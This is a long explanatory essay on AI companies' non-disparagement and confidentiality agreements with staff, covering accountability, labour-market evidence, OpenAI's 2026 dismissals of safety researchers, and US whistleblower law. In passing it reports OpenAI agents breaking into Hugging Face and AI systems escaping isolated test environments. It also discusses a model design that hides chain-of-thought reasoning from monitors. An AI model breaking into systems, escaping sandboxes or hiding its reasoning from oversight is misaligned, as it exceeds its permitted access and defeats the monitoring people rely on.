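After pushback, Hilton wrote that his first comment had come across too strongly. He called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued these agreements so widely without letting people disclose them, and accepted that the damage was greater when the signer was prominent and credible. Another participant said that taking such a job without disclosing the agreement was a breach of trust. One commenter called this unfair to individuals without clear evidence that the agreement had affected their decisions.

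Someone asked how anyone could get that evidence, since an evaluator who holds back because of a contract looks the same as one with nothing critical to say. Someone else suggested looking for a person who said something bland while in a position of trust that required a judgement about OpenAI. It would also have to emerge later that the person probably knew something bad and withheld it because of the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality.

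This standard is reasonable for accusing someone of misconduct, but it would be a bad one for deciding what officials should disclose. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can't see whether an interest has influenced a decision. An American federal judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its cases, even if nobody proves that the shares would have changed the ruling.

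Of the nine, only Barnes described in the discussion what it was like to have signed. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. As far as she could recall, the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and to trust her with confidential information. People are not very good at judging what has influenced them, but her account suggests that signing had an effect that selling the equity would not remove.

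On disclosure, aysja had the better argument. An evaluator's employer and readers should know if she has promised not to criticise a company she evaluates, even if she would have written the same report without that promise. The signers were not necessarily dishonest. Nobody in the discussion showed that any of them had gone easy on OpenAI, and OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the secrecy because it required it. But a signer could still have turned down the new job or asked OpenAI for permission to tell the new employer.

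The commenter who had defended the signers suggested that people taking independent leadership positions should clearly state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations, and that there should be a consistent policy on selling equity. Such a statement would work better than voluntary canaries because every candidate would have to answer. Someone under a self-concealing clause could not truthfully sign it or explain why not. They would have to get a waiver or withdraw, and the employer could probably guess the reason.

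## Whether these agreements weaken accountability

An AI company is accountable to outsiders if they can find out what it has done and make it answer for it. Customers, recruits, regulators and voters can all put pressure on a company, but only over things they know about. The argument that silence agreements weaken accountability has four premises:

1. Outsiders depend on insiders to learn about dangers and broken commitments.
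2. The agreements make signers say less, even when a court would not enforce them.
3. Hiding the agreements stops the public, recruits and regulators from allowing for this.
4. No other source of information makes up for the loss.

The agreements can weaken accountability even if some of the premises are only partly true. If other sources supply half of the information signers would have disclosed, the agreements still do harm, but less.

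### What outsiders need insiders for

People familiar with the situation told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI gave its staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Nobody could have learned this by using the model, and a company can truthfully announce that it tested a model without saying how long the testers had. Staff are also usually the first to know when a company has stopped keeping a promise.

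But some of the most alarming news of 2026 reached the public without a whistleblower. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three writers, who help AI whistleblowers, use this record to argue that companies can't police themselves. The record also shows that outsiders can sometimes discover a serious failure without an insider's help. And companies do report some failures themselves. Google, Meta and Anthropic all reported in 2026 that AI systems had escaped from supposedly isolated test environments, according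 to Common Dreams.

Outsiders need insiders most for early warnings, and less for news of harm that has already reached someone outside the company. When an AI agent attacks a website, the victim can complain, but a rushed safety test harms nobody unless something later goes wrong, and by then it may be too late to repeat the test.

### Whether signers say less

Nobody has measured how much more AI company staff would have said without these clauses. The best evidence comes from other workers and from related contracts.

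Some US states enforce non-compete clauses and others don't, so researchers can check whether a clause affects people even where it has no legal force. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force. In both kinds of state, workers with a non-compete changed jobs less often and were more likely to move to a non-competitor. Even where the clause was unenforceable, workers often gave it as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer.

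An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), gives more detail. For employees bound by a noncompete, the clause was a factor in turning down about 40% of the offers they received from competitors. Employees who believed that their employer would sue and that a court would side with it were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer because of the clause. A reminder from the employer was associated with a 39-point increase in that likelihood, and once the researchers took reminders into account, beliefs about the courts mattered much less. Whether employees saw their noncompete as a barrier did not depend on how strictly their state actually enforced such clauses.

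The researchers call some of their comparisons descriptive, because good employers may both use non-competes and keep their staff longer. About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision to move. Some may never have wanted to join a competitor, and a clause can deter many people while leaving most signers unaffected.

Correcting people's beliefs about the law helps only partly. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think even a clearly unenforceable non-compete is enforceable. Giving employees accurate information about their own clause changed their beliefs and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect whether they would take a new job.

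A promise of silence is probably more effective than a non-compete. Many workers obey non-competes even though they may give up a better salary by doing so. Ruth would usually earn nothing by criticising her old company, so a weaker threat might keep her quiet. OpenAI's letters to departing staff were also a more forceful reminder than most, since they mentioned the equity at stake. But AI researchers can often afford a lawyer, and some feel a duty to warn people about a danger, which is a stronger motive than most people have for changing jobs. The study makes it likely that unenforceable clauses silence some AI staff, but its 40% figure is not an estimate of how many.

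In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) measured speech directly by looking at what happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously.

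The three states passed other workplace laws at around the same time as the NDA laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison of reviews would have been misleading. The researchers also compared these states with the rest of the country, and industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are less common. About 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had an NDA, against 41% in construction. Reviews became more negative in the three states, especially in industries like professional services, as would be expected if the NDA laws made people more candid.

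The researchers estimated that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. In an average industry about 60% of workers had one, so the expected fall was

0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16 stars,

or about 5% of the average rating of 3.5. The reviews changed in other ways too.

| Measure | Change in an average industry |
|---|---|
| One-star reviews | Up 16% |
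| Five-star reviews | Down 14.5% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up 8% |
| Reviews that mention harassment or bullying | Up 22% |
| Reviewers who conceal part of their identity | Down 20% |

People who write negative reviews usually reveal less about themselves. After the laws, reviewers wrote more negative reviews and revealed more about themselves, which suggests they feared retaliation less. Complaints to the federal agencies for workplace discrimination and safety also rose. The version of the study published in 2026 has similar results, with ratings down about 6% and mentions of harassment up 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute.

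Press coverage matters more for accountability than Glassdoor reviews do. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) studies the same three laws by comparing press coverage of companies headquartered in those states with coverage of companies headquartered elsewhere, from 2018 to 2021. Journalists wrote more about the affected companies, and the extra articles were mostly negative and about legal issues, crime and social responsibility. More articles cited employees as sources. Share prices also reacted more strongly to negative articles, so investors were probably learning something new from them.

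These results apply only partly to AI companies. The laws protected people who talked about unlawful conduct, whereas many complaints about AI safety concern lawful decisions, such as allowing nine days for a test. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs rather than the laws' wording. In the press study, the increase came mainly from companies with many employees, where leaks are harder to trace, and only from companies that already attracted a lot of coverage. AI companies attract plenty of coverage, but a safety team may be so small that managers can guess who spoke to a reporter.

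The Glassdoor results may understate how much the laws help people like Ruth. Anonymous reviewers already had some protection before the laws, but a former safety researcher has to use her own name if she wants the public to give weight to her experience. She has more to fear from a contract, so removing it helps her more.

Both groups of researchers count non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements together. Their work is good evidence that contracts keep people quiet, but it can't show how much of the silence comes from the promise not to criticise.

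### Pressures stronger than the clause

Beth Barnes of METR thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power and the wish to look neutral mattered more than the non-disparagement clause she had signed. She argued that confidentiality already forbids any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so the clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

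She used the term "informal power" to mean that a company might become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct. Withdrawing its non-disparagement clauses would not remove any of these pressures.

Barnes is probably right that confidentiality matters more, but she understates what the non-disparagement clause can suppress. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had seen OpenAI from the inside, revealed no secrets when he said he had lost trust in its leaders, but he told the public something it could not have learned from the company's website. An insider's overall judgement is useful even when the insider can't give the evidence for it, and a non-disparagement clause can suppress that judgement.

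Former staff have also criticised AI companies despite such clauses. Liguori and Kirsch criticised Google's military work while under a lifelong ban. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI and the agreements that kept staff quiet. In 2025 Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, joined a public appeal to stop the company's restructuring. "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed," Stiennon said in a statement that NBC DFW quoted.

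However, several of these critics were free to speak. Kokotajlo, who helped organise the June letter, had refused to sign the exit agreement. The letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from the clause, and Jacob Hilton, another signatory, had been under one of the agreements until shortly before. The timing fits the idea that the clause had been keeping people quiet, although the publicity in May would have encouraged them to speak anyway.

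The June letter is better evidence for Barnes's view that confidentiality matters more. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details the critics offered. In the New York Times article about the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer thought the signatories' other agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin, though they may also have had little more to tell.

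The signatories evidently thought both kinds of promise were a problem. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, two of their four requests to AI companies were to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism related to risk, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them have failed.

Kokotajlo also described informal pressure. He told Fortune (2024) that people inside OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. This pressure does not come from exit agreements, because it affects people who have not left.

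### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

A more recent dispute at OpenAI concerned confidentiality alone. On 1 October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

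The background was a disagreement about how AI models reason. Many models write out their working in a "chain of thought", which lets people check what the models are doing. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of this working. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, the security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the Signal app. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

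The investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, who denies it. Greenblatt had proposed that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni had been promoting a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak had reason to be in touch with Greenblatt because OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

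OpenAI said its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

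The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI told Korbak that he had talked to a third party through unsanctioned channels. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it hard to see why OpenAI dismissed her.

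Wiblin thought the stated reasons were weak enough to look like pretexts. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". They may be right, but OpenAI could also have evidence it can't publish without revealing the secret it is protecting. The researchers' messages disappeared, so the company can't read them and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. Outsiders have no good way to decide who is telling the truth.

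OpenAI did not accuse any of the three of disparaging it. The three criticised the company in an open letter about a week after the dismissals became public, and OpenAI replied with a statement the next day. These dismissals could have happened even if every AI company had already abolished non-disparagement clauses.

They may also have silenced other people. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers worried in their letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable, because OpenAI says many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations, and an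 employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### What hiding the agreements adds

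Nobody has compared workers under a secret agreement with workers under an open one. The case that secrecy does extra harm therefore depends on reasoning, such as the probability examples about silent former staff, and on what happened when the agreements became public.

For about five years OpenAI kept its provision for cancelling equity, but it began releasing former staff within a week of Vox's first report. Anthropic started to remove its own terms soon afterwards. Neither the law nor the clauses had changed, but recruits, reporters and current staff now knew about the clauses, which suggests that secrecy had protected them better than any legal argument could.

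Someone choosing between two AI companies may look at what former staff say about each, and will be misled if one has secretly bought its former staff's silence. Sockin and colleagues found some evidence of this in the wider labour market. After the three states limited NDAs, average ratings varied more from one employer to another, which made good employers easier to tell from bad ones. The estimates were noisy, but *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* reports consistent results. After states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved, and companies filled vacancies faster. Employers seem to treat staff better when they expect applicants to find out.

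Regulators are better placed than recruits because they can demand answers. But, as with J.P. Morgan's clients, they can only question people they know about.

Secrecy probably misleads people less now than it did before 2024. Careful reporters covering AI companies know that such clauses have existed and will ask former staff about them. Most people will not consider that possibility, and even reporters can only guess which companies still use them.

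### Whether other sources fill the gap

Outside evaluators are the most promising substitute for former staff. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in gave the public a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and caused widespread alarm. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In a White House accord in September, companies also promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, though President Trump described the commitments only as "morally binding".

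Evaluators can examine records, while a former employee has to rely on memory, and nobody can dismiss evaluators' findings as a disgruntled worker's complaints. But the company decides what they may see and publish. Korbak says he warned OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate the break-in. METR said OpenAI redacted some findings from the later trial. Anthropic's agreement excludes the design of its models.

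Evaluators also depend on staff to tell them where to look. After her dismissal, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, evaluators can't fully replace insiders who speak openly, because the evaluators themselves need insiders to be candid.

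Anonymous tips avoid some of these problems. Holstead and colleagues mention an Amazon employee who posted on Reddit about discrimination, believing that Amazon would dismiss anyone who broke an NDA by going to the press. But anonymous sources are hard to question, and they can't easily correct a story that gets details wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the September report about Astra "confused". An anonymous source who wanted to defend or correct the report would have had to risk exposure.

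Regulators, courts and AI whistleblower laws can help uncover what these agreements hide, at least for concerns that fall within their rules. Together they probably reveal much of what the public would want to know about an incident that has already happened. They are less likely to reveal an experienced employee's judgement that a company is becoming careless, because no rule requires anyone to report it and an evaluator may not be there long enough to notice. So they can make up for some of the information lost, but almost nothing replaces early warnings that rest on judgement.

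### The case for secrecy

Security is the best reason for AI companies to keep secrets. Their models are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. In October 2026, authorities arrested a person accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting room.

Spreading some technical details could also make AI more dangerous. The three dismissed researchers feared designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki, who was on the other side of the dispute, also worried that companies might race to build models that nobody could monitor. Someone who leaked the details of such a design to warn about it could help competitors copy it. Even from a vague warning, competitors might learn that the idea works. AI companies therefore have a reason to restrict what safety researchers reveal, one that most employers don't have.

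Commercial secrets deserve protection too, but companies may overestimate how much they need broad contracts to protect them. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket (2026)*, a law review note, argues that other areas of law already protect most of businesses' valuable information. Holstead and colleagues found no changes in financial news after states limited NDAs, though the laws left trade secrets protected.

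An experiment with non-competes gives companies some further reassurance. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr randomly varied the clauses in about 14,000 job offers that two finance firms made to freelance recruiters. Without a non-compete, workers moved between the competing firms 30–57% more often, but the researchers found no sign that they leaked information. Freelance recruiters don't know the design of an AI model, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI, but it suggests that companies can be wrong about how much a restriction protects them.

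Companies can also reasonably fear that a former employee will be mistaken, or will exaggerate a danger to win an argument about AI policy. A non-disparagement clause is a poor remedy because it also suppresses fair and accurate criticism. The Financial Times article *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) calls such agreements overkill when employers can already sue for defamation. AI companies can also reply to criticism, as Microsoft did about Bing and OpenAI did about the dismissals. Confidentiality makes mistaken criticism harder to correct, since critics can't show their evidence and companies may not want to show theirs.

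Limits on paying for silence might also make disputes harder to settle. Critics raised a related concern when California restricted secret settlements in cases of sexual assault, harassment and discrimination, but the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reported that the dramatic harms they predicted did not happen. This is only mildly reassuring, because harassment settlements differ greatly from AI safety.

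The last defence is that people speak more freely inside a company when they trust their colleagues. In its statement about the dismissals, OpenAI wrote that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". This is a serious point, especially for safety teams, because an engineer who has made a dangerous mistake should be able to admit it in a meeting without reading about it in a newspaper. But if Ruth was in that meeting, her duty of confidentiality already forbids her to repeat what the engineer said. A further ban on calling the company careless after she leaves does little to protect the engineer. And a company that enforces confidentiality in ways its staff can't predict will lose some of the candour it wanted to protect.

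These reasons mostly support confidentiality, with much weaker support for a ban on criticism and almost none for hiding the agreement. A former employee who says "I promised not to criticise them" doesn't help a spy or a competitor, or repeat anything a colleague said in confidence. If the worry is that former staff are partisan, knowing that other people have promised to stay quiet will help the public judge the remaining critics.

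A company's best argument for hiding the agreement is that people would read too much into it. Even if Ruth's clause came from a law firm's template, a reporter might write that the company had paid to cover something up. That would be unfair, but the company could prevent most of the misunderstanding by publishing its standard exit agreement and explaining that everyone gets the same one.

Privacy is a better reason in a few cases. If Ruth had settled a harassment complaint, she might not want anyone to know about the settlement. The contract could then forbid the company to reveal it but let her decide whether to do so herself.

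## Reports the law protects whatever the contract says

Even if Ruth has promised never to reveal her old company's secrets or criticise it, she is still free to report some kinds of wrongdoing. Such a report is called a protected disclosure. Depending on the statute, the law may stop the company from enforcing the contract against her, from punishing her in other ways, or both.

Whether the law protects a report usually depends on its subject, its recipient and what the speaker believed. Suppose the company told investors that its unreleased model had never helped with a cyberattack, and Ruth knows that it helped with one in 14 of 200 trials. If she tells the SEC, she is reporting possible securities fraud to the agency that polices it, and she has good grounds for believing it. If she tells a newspaper, she has reported to the wrong recipient. If the company never told investors anything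 about cyberattacks, her report may be on the wrong subject, however dangerous the model is. And if she is repeating a rumour, she may not have enough reason to believe it.

The SEC's whistleblower rules (2014) protect a person from retaliation only if they have "a reasonable belief" that the information relates to a possible violation of securities law. Someone who is honestly mistaken can meet that standard.

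### Reports to the SEC

Rule 21F-17(a), which J.P. Morgan broke, forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Impeding includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The main exception is for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

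A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. The SEC brought its first case of this kind in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company. KBR made employees it interviewed in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from coming forward. KBR still paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* describes a series of later settlements, many of them about the wording of separation agreements.

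The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. Being privately held therefore doesn't exempt OpenAI from the rule.

The subject of a report is a bigger obstacle for AI staff, because a report that a model is dangerous is not automatically a report about securities. Ruth has to connect the danger to something investors were told, or should have been told. This is easier at a company that makes detailed safety claims while raising money than at one that says little.

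Even when the rule applies, it mainly lets the SEC punish the company. It doesn't pay Ruth's legal bills, and courts have generally not let individuals sue under it. Protection against retaliation comes from other provisions. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the rule, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud to a manager, but mostly at companies with public shareholders. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore gave its staff that protection, which OpenAI's staff still lack.

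### The complaint against OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, lawyers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, about OpenAI's contracts. They represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint with copies of the agreements, and the letter urged the SEC's commissioners to approve an investigation. The Washington Post published the story on 13 July.

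Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four violations alleged in the letter, which cited earlier SEC cases to support each one.

| Alleged fault in OpenAI's agreements | An earlier case the letter cited |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC | Brink's, 2022 |
| Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | KBR, 2015 |
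| Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law | J.P. Morgan, 2024 |
| Staff gave up the money that the government pays to whistleblowers | BlueLinx, 2016 |

The first allegation is hard to reconcile with the exit agreement that Vox published, which allowed signers to go to federal agencies. But that passage was about legal claims, so a worried signer might have thought it didn't cover an unprompted tip. In their letter, the whistleblowers also complained about contracts people signed to get a job, and some of those may not have had such a passage. Their copies of the contracts are not public, so outsiders can't check.

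The second claim, that employees must ask the company before talking to a regulator, would be the most serious if true. Asking would reveal an employee to the people she wants to report and give them time to prepare.

The third concerns self-concealing clauses directly, but the precedent supports only part of it. The SEC penalised J.P. Morgan because its clients could not approach the agency on their own initiative, but it left in place the wording about the agreement's existence. On that reasoning, OpenAI could not use its secrecy clause to stop Ruth from showing her exit agreement to the SEC, though it could still use the clause to stop her from telling a reporter about it.

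The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Someone who has waived the right to an award can still report, but has less reason to risk their career by doing so.

By July OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, and it could have argued that the problem was solved. The lawyers anticipated this argument in their letter, noting that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though KBR had drafted its statement before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and had agreed to correct the wording and write to people who had signed. They wanted OpenAI to pay a penalty and to tell every current and former employee that the improper terms were void. A fine like KBR's would have been trivial for a company worth $80 billion, but an official finding would have given other AI companies a reason to check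 their own contracts.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August with three questions, to be answered by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and whether he could see the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. Any request for permission would have shown that some staff thought they needed it, while an answer of "none" could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

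OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Neither statement addressed the allegations about consent and awards. If OpenAI sent Grassley fuller answers, they do not seem to be public.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known, more than two years later. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential and doesn't announce when it drops one. The lack of a known penalty is weak evidence that the contracts were lawful, since the SEC may have decided that corrected contracts at a private company were not worth its time.

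### Trade secrets

Handing documents to an official carries a separate risk because AI companies treat so much of their work as trade secrets. Under federal law, stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, and the owner can also sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people who report wrongdoing an immunity, found in section 1833(b) of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

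Ruth can't be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if she does it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public. If the company retaliates and she sues, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

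Under these conditions, the immunity can cover someone who takes a few relevant pages to a prosecutor, but not someone who gives the same pages to a journalist. It also wouldn't cover a report to the European Union's AI Office, because the officials must be American. It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the pages.

The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law, and Ruth's confidentiality agreement is a contract. Her 14 failures may not be a trade secret, in which case the company would sue her for breach of contract and the immunity would not directly apply. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reports a crime to the authorities, because enforcing it would be contrary to public policy. She would probably win, but she would be relying on a judge's view of public policy instead of a clear statute.

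The Act also requires employers to mention the immunity in any agreement about confidential information that they make with an employee, contractor or consultant. A reference to a policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. An employer that leaves the notice out can still sue, but according to GovInfo it can't collect exemplary damages or lawyers' fees from a person who did not receive it. Exemplary damages can be up to twice the ordinary damages. If a court found that an employee had acted maliciously and caused a $1 million loss, the missing notice could save her up to $2 million plus the fees. This gives companies that expect to sue a real incentive to include the notice, but it has no effect on a company that only wants its staff to worry about being sued.

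### Severance terms and the labour board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law in most private companies, objected to promises of silence on different grounds. In June 2020 a Michigan hospital laid off 11 employees who greeted patients at its surgery centre. It offered them severance if they agreed never to make statements that could "disparage or harm the image of" the hospital. All 11 signed the agreement, which also required them to keep its terms secret from everyone except a spouse and professional advisers.

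In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB ruled that the hospital broke the law merely by offering these terms, whether or not anyone signed or the hospital meant any harm. Employees have a right to act together over their pay and working conditions. They can take a labour dispute to colleagues, agencies, newspapers and social media, so long as they are not maliciously untruthful or so disloyal that they lose the law's protection. The non-disparagement clause would have barred nearly all of this.

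The Board also objected to the secrecy, because a signer could not disclose "even the existence of an unlawful provision", so colleagues and the Board might never learn about it. If the Board could act only after someone had signed and then come forward, a company would risk little by trying an unlawful clause. This reasoning fits AI companies' exit agreements well, because OpenAI's clause stayed in use for years while its signers were forbidden to describe it.

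The ruling has had a difficult time since.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A federal appeals court enforces the Board's order against the hospital |
| February 2025 | The Board's acting General Counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdraws guidance on enforcing the ruling |
| March 2026 | A judge at the agency applies the ruling against Valley Radiology |
| April 2026 | The Board applies it against Prime Communications |
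| August 2026 | A new General Counsel asks the Board to overrule it, and Republicans gain a third vote |

In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit upheld the order "in light of" the hospital's other violations, which were laying people off and offering them severance without consulting their union. The court did not need to decide whether the offer alone would have been unlawful, so it gave the ruling less support than the result suggests. As Perkins Coie (2026) explains, the ruling stayed in force after the guidance was withdrawn, so the withdrawal changed less than it seemed to.

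The Board's April decision was unanimous, but its two Republican members applied *McLaren Macomb* only as existing precedent and were open to reconsidering it (NLRB, 2026). By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and a third Republican joined in August. That month, Carey (2026) told regional offices in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that she was asking the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the Valley Radiology case. Until it does, her offices are to keep applying the current law.

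Jackson Lewis' *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported in mid-November that the Board had dealt with only one of the 13 areas on Carey's list. The Republicans will probably lose their third vote when the chairman's term ends in December 2027. *McLaren Macomb* was apparently still the law at the end of November 2026, but a company drafting a severance agreement would be sensible to expect it to be overruled.

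Carey wants the Board to forbid only agreements that contain an explicit and overly broad waiver of labour rights, according to Mondaq's *New NLRB General Counsel Signals Sweeping Changes To Biden-Era Labor Precedent*. That standard might well allow a clause like OpenAI's, which bans criticism in general and doesn't mention labour rights.

The ruling still leaves a large gap because it protects only non-supervisory employees (Thompson Coburn, 2026). Broadly, a supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees on the company's behalf. Ruth, who ran tests, would probably be covered. The head of her team might not be, although she would know more than Ruth about why the company shortened the tests.

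The protected speech also has to concern working conditions. Ruth could complain publicly that the company had made her team work through the night to finish testing in nine days. If she complained instead that nine days was too short to tell whether the model was safe for the public, the company could answer that she was disagreeing about its product. The two complaints can overlap, and a careful lawyer would advise her to emphasize the first.

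### California's limits

State laws also restrict promises of silence, though Farella Braun + Martel's *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision* describes them as mostly about sexual harassment. California's go further than most. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code has barred employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The ban covers terms set as a condition of employment or a raise, as well as those in separation agreements.

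A separation agreement that restricts what the employee can say about working conditions must tell her that she can still discuss harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". Her belief must be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. The statute lets her discuss these things with anyone, including a newspaper, while the SEC's rule and the trade-secret immunity protect disclosures to a narrower set of recipients.

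The statute is narrower in the subjects it covers. An employer can still protect confidential information unrelated to unlawful acts in the workplace. If Ruth's manager had falsified a safety record that the law required, she would have a strong case for speaking about it. It is less clear that a misleading claim to customers happens "in the workplace" as the legislature meant the phrase, since the law grew out of concern about harassment. The statute would not help her if the company released a risky model that no law prohibited.

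Another Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report to a government agency or to a manager who can investigate, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken any state or federal law or regulation. Neither law protects a warning to the public about conduct that is legal. California has since passed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections specifically for AI developers' staff.

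### Whistleblowing law in Britain

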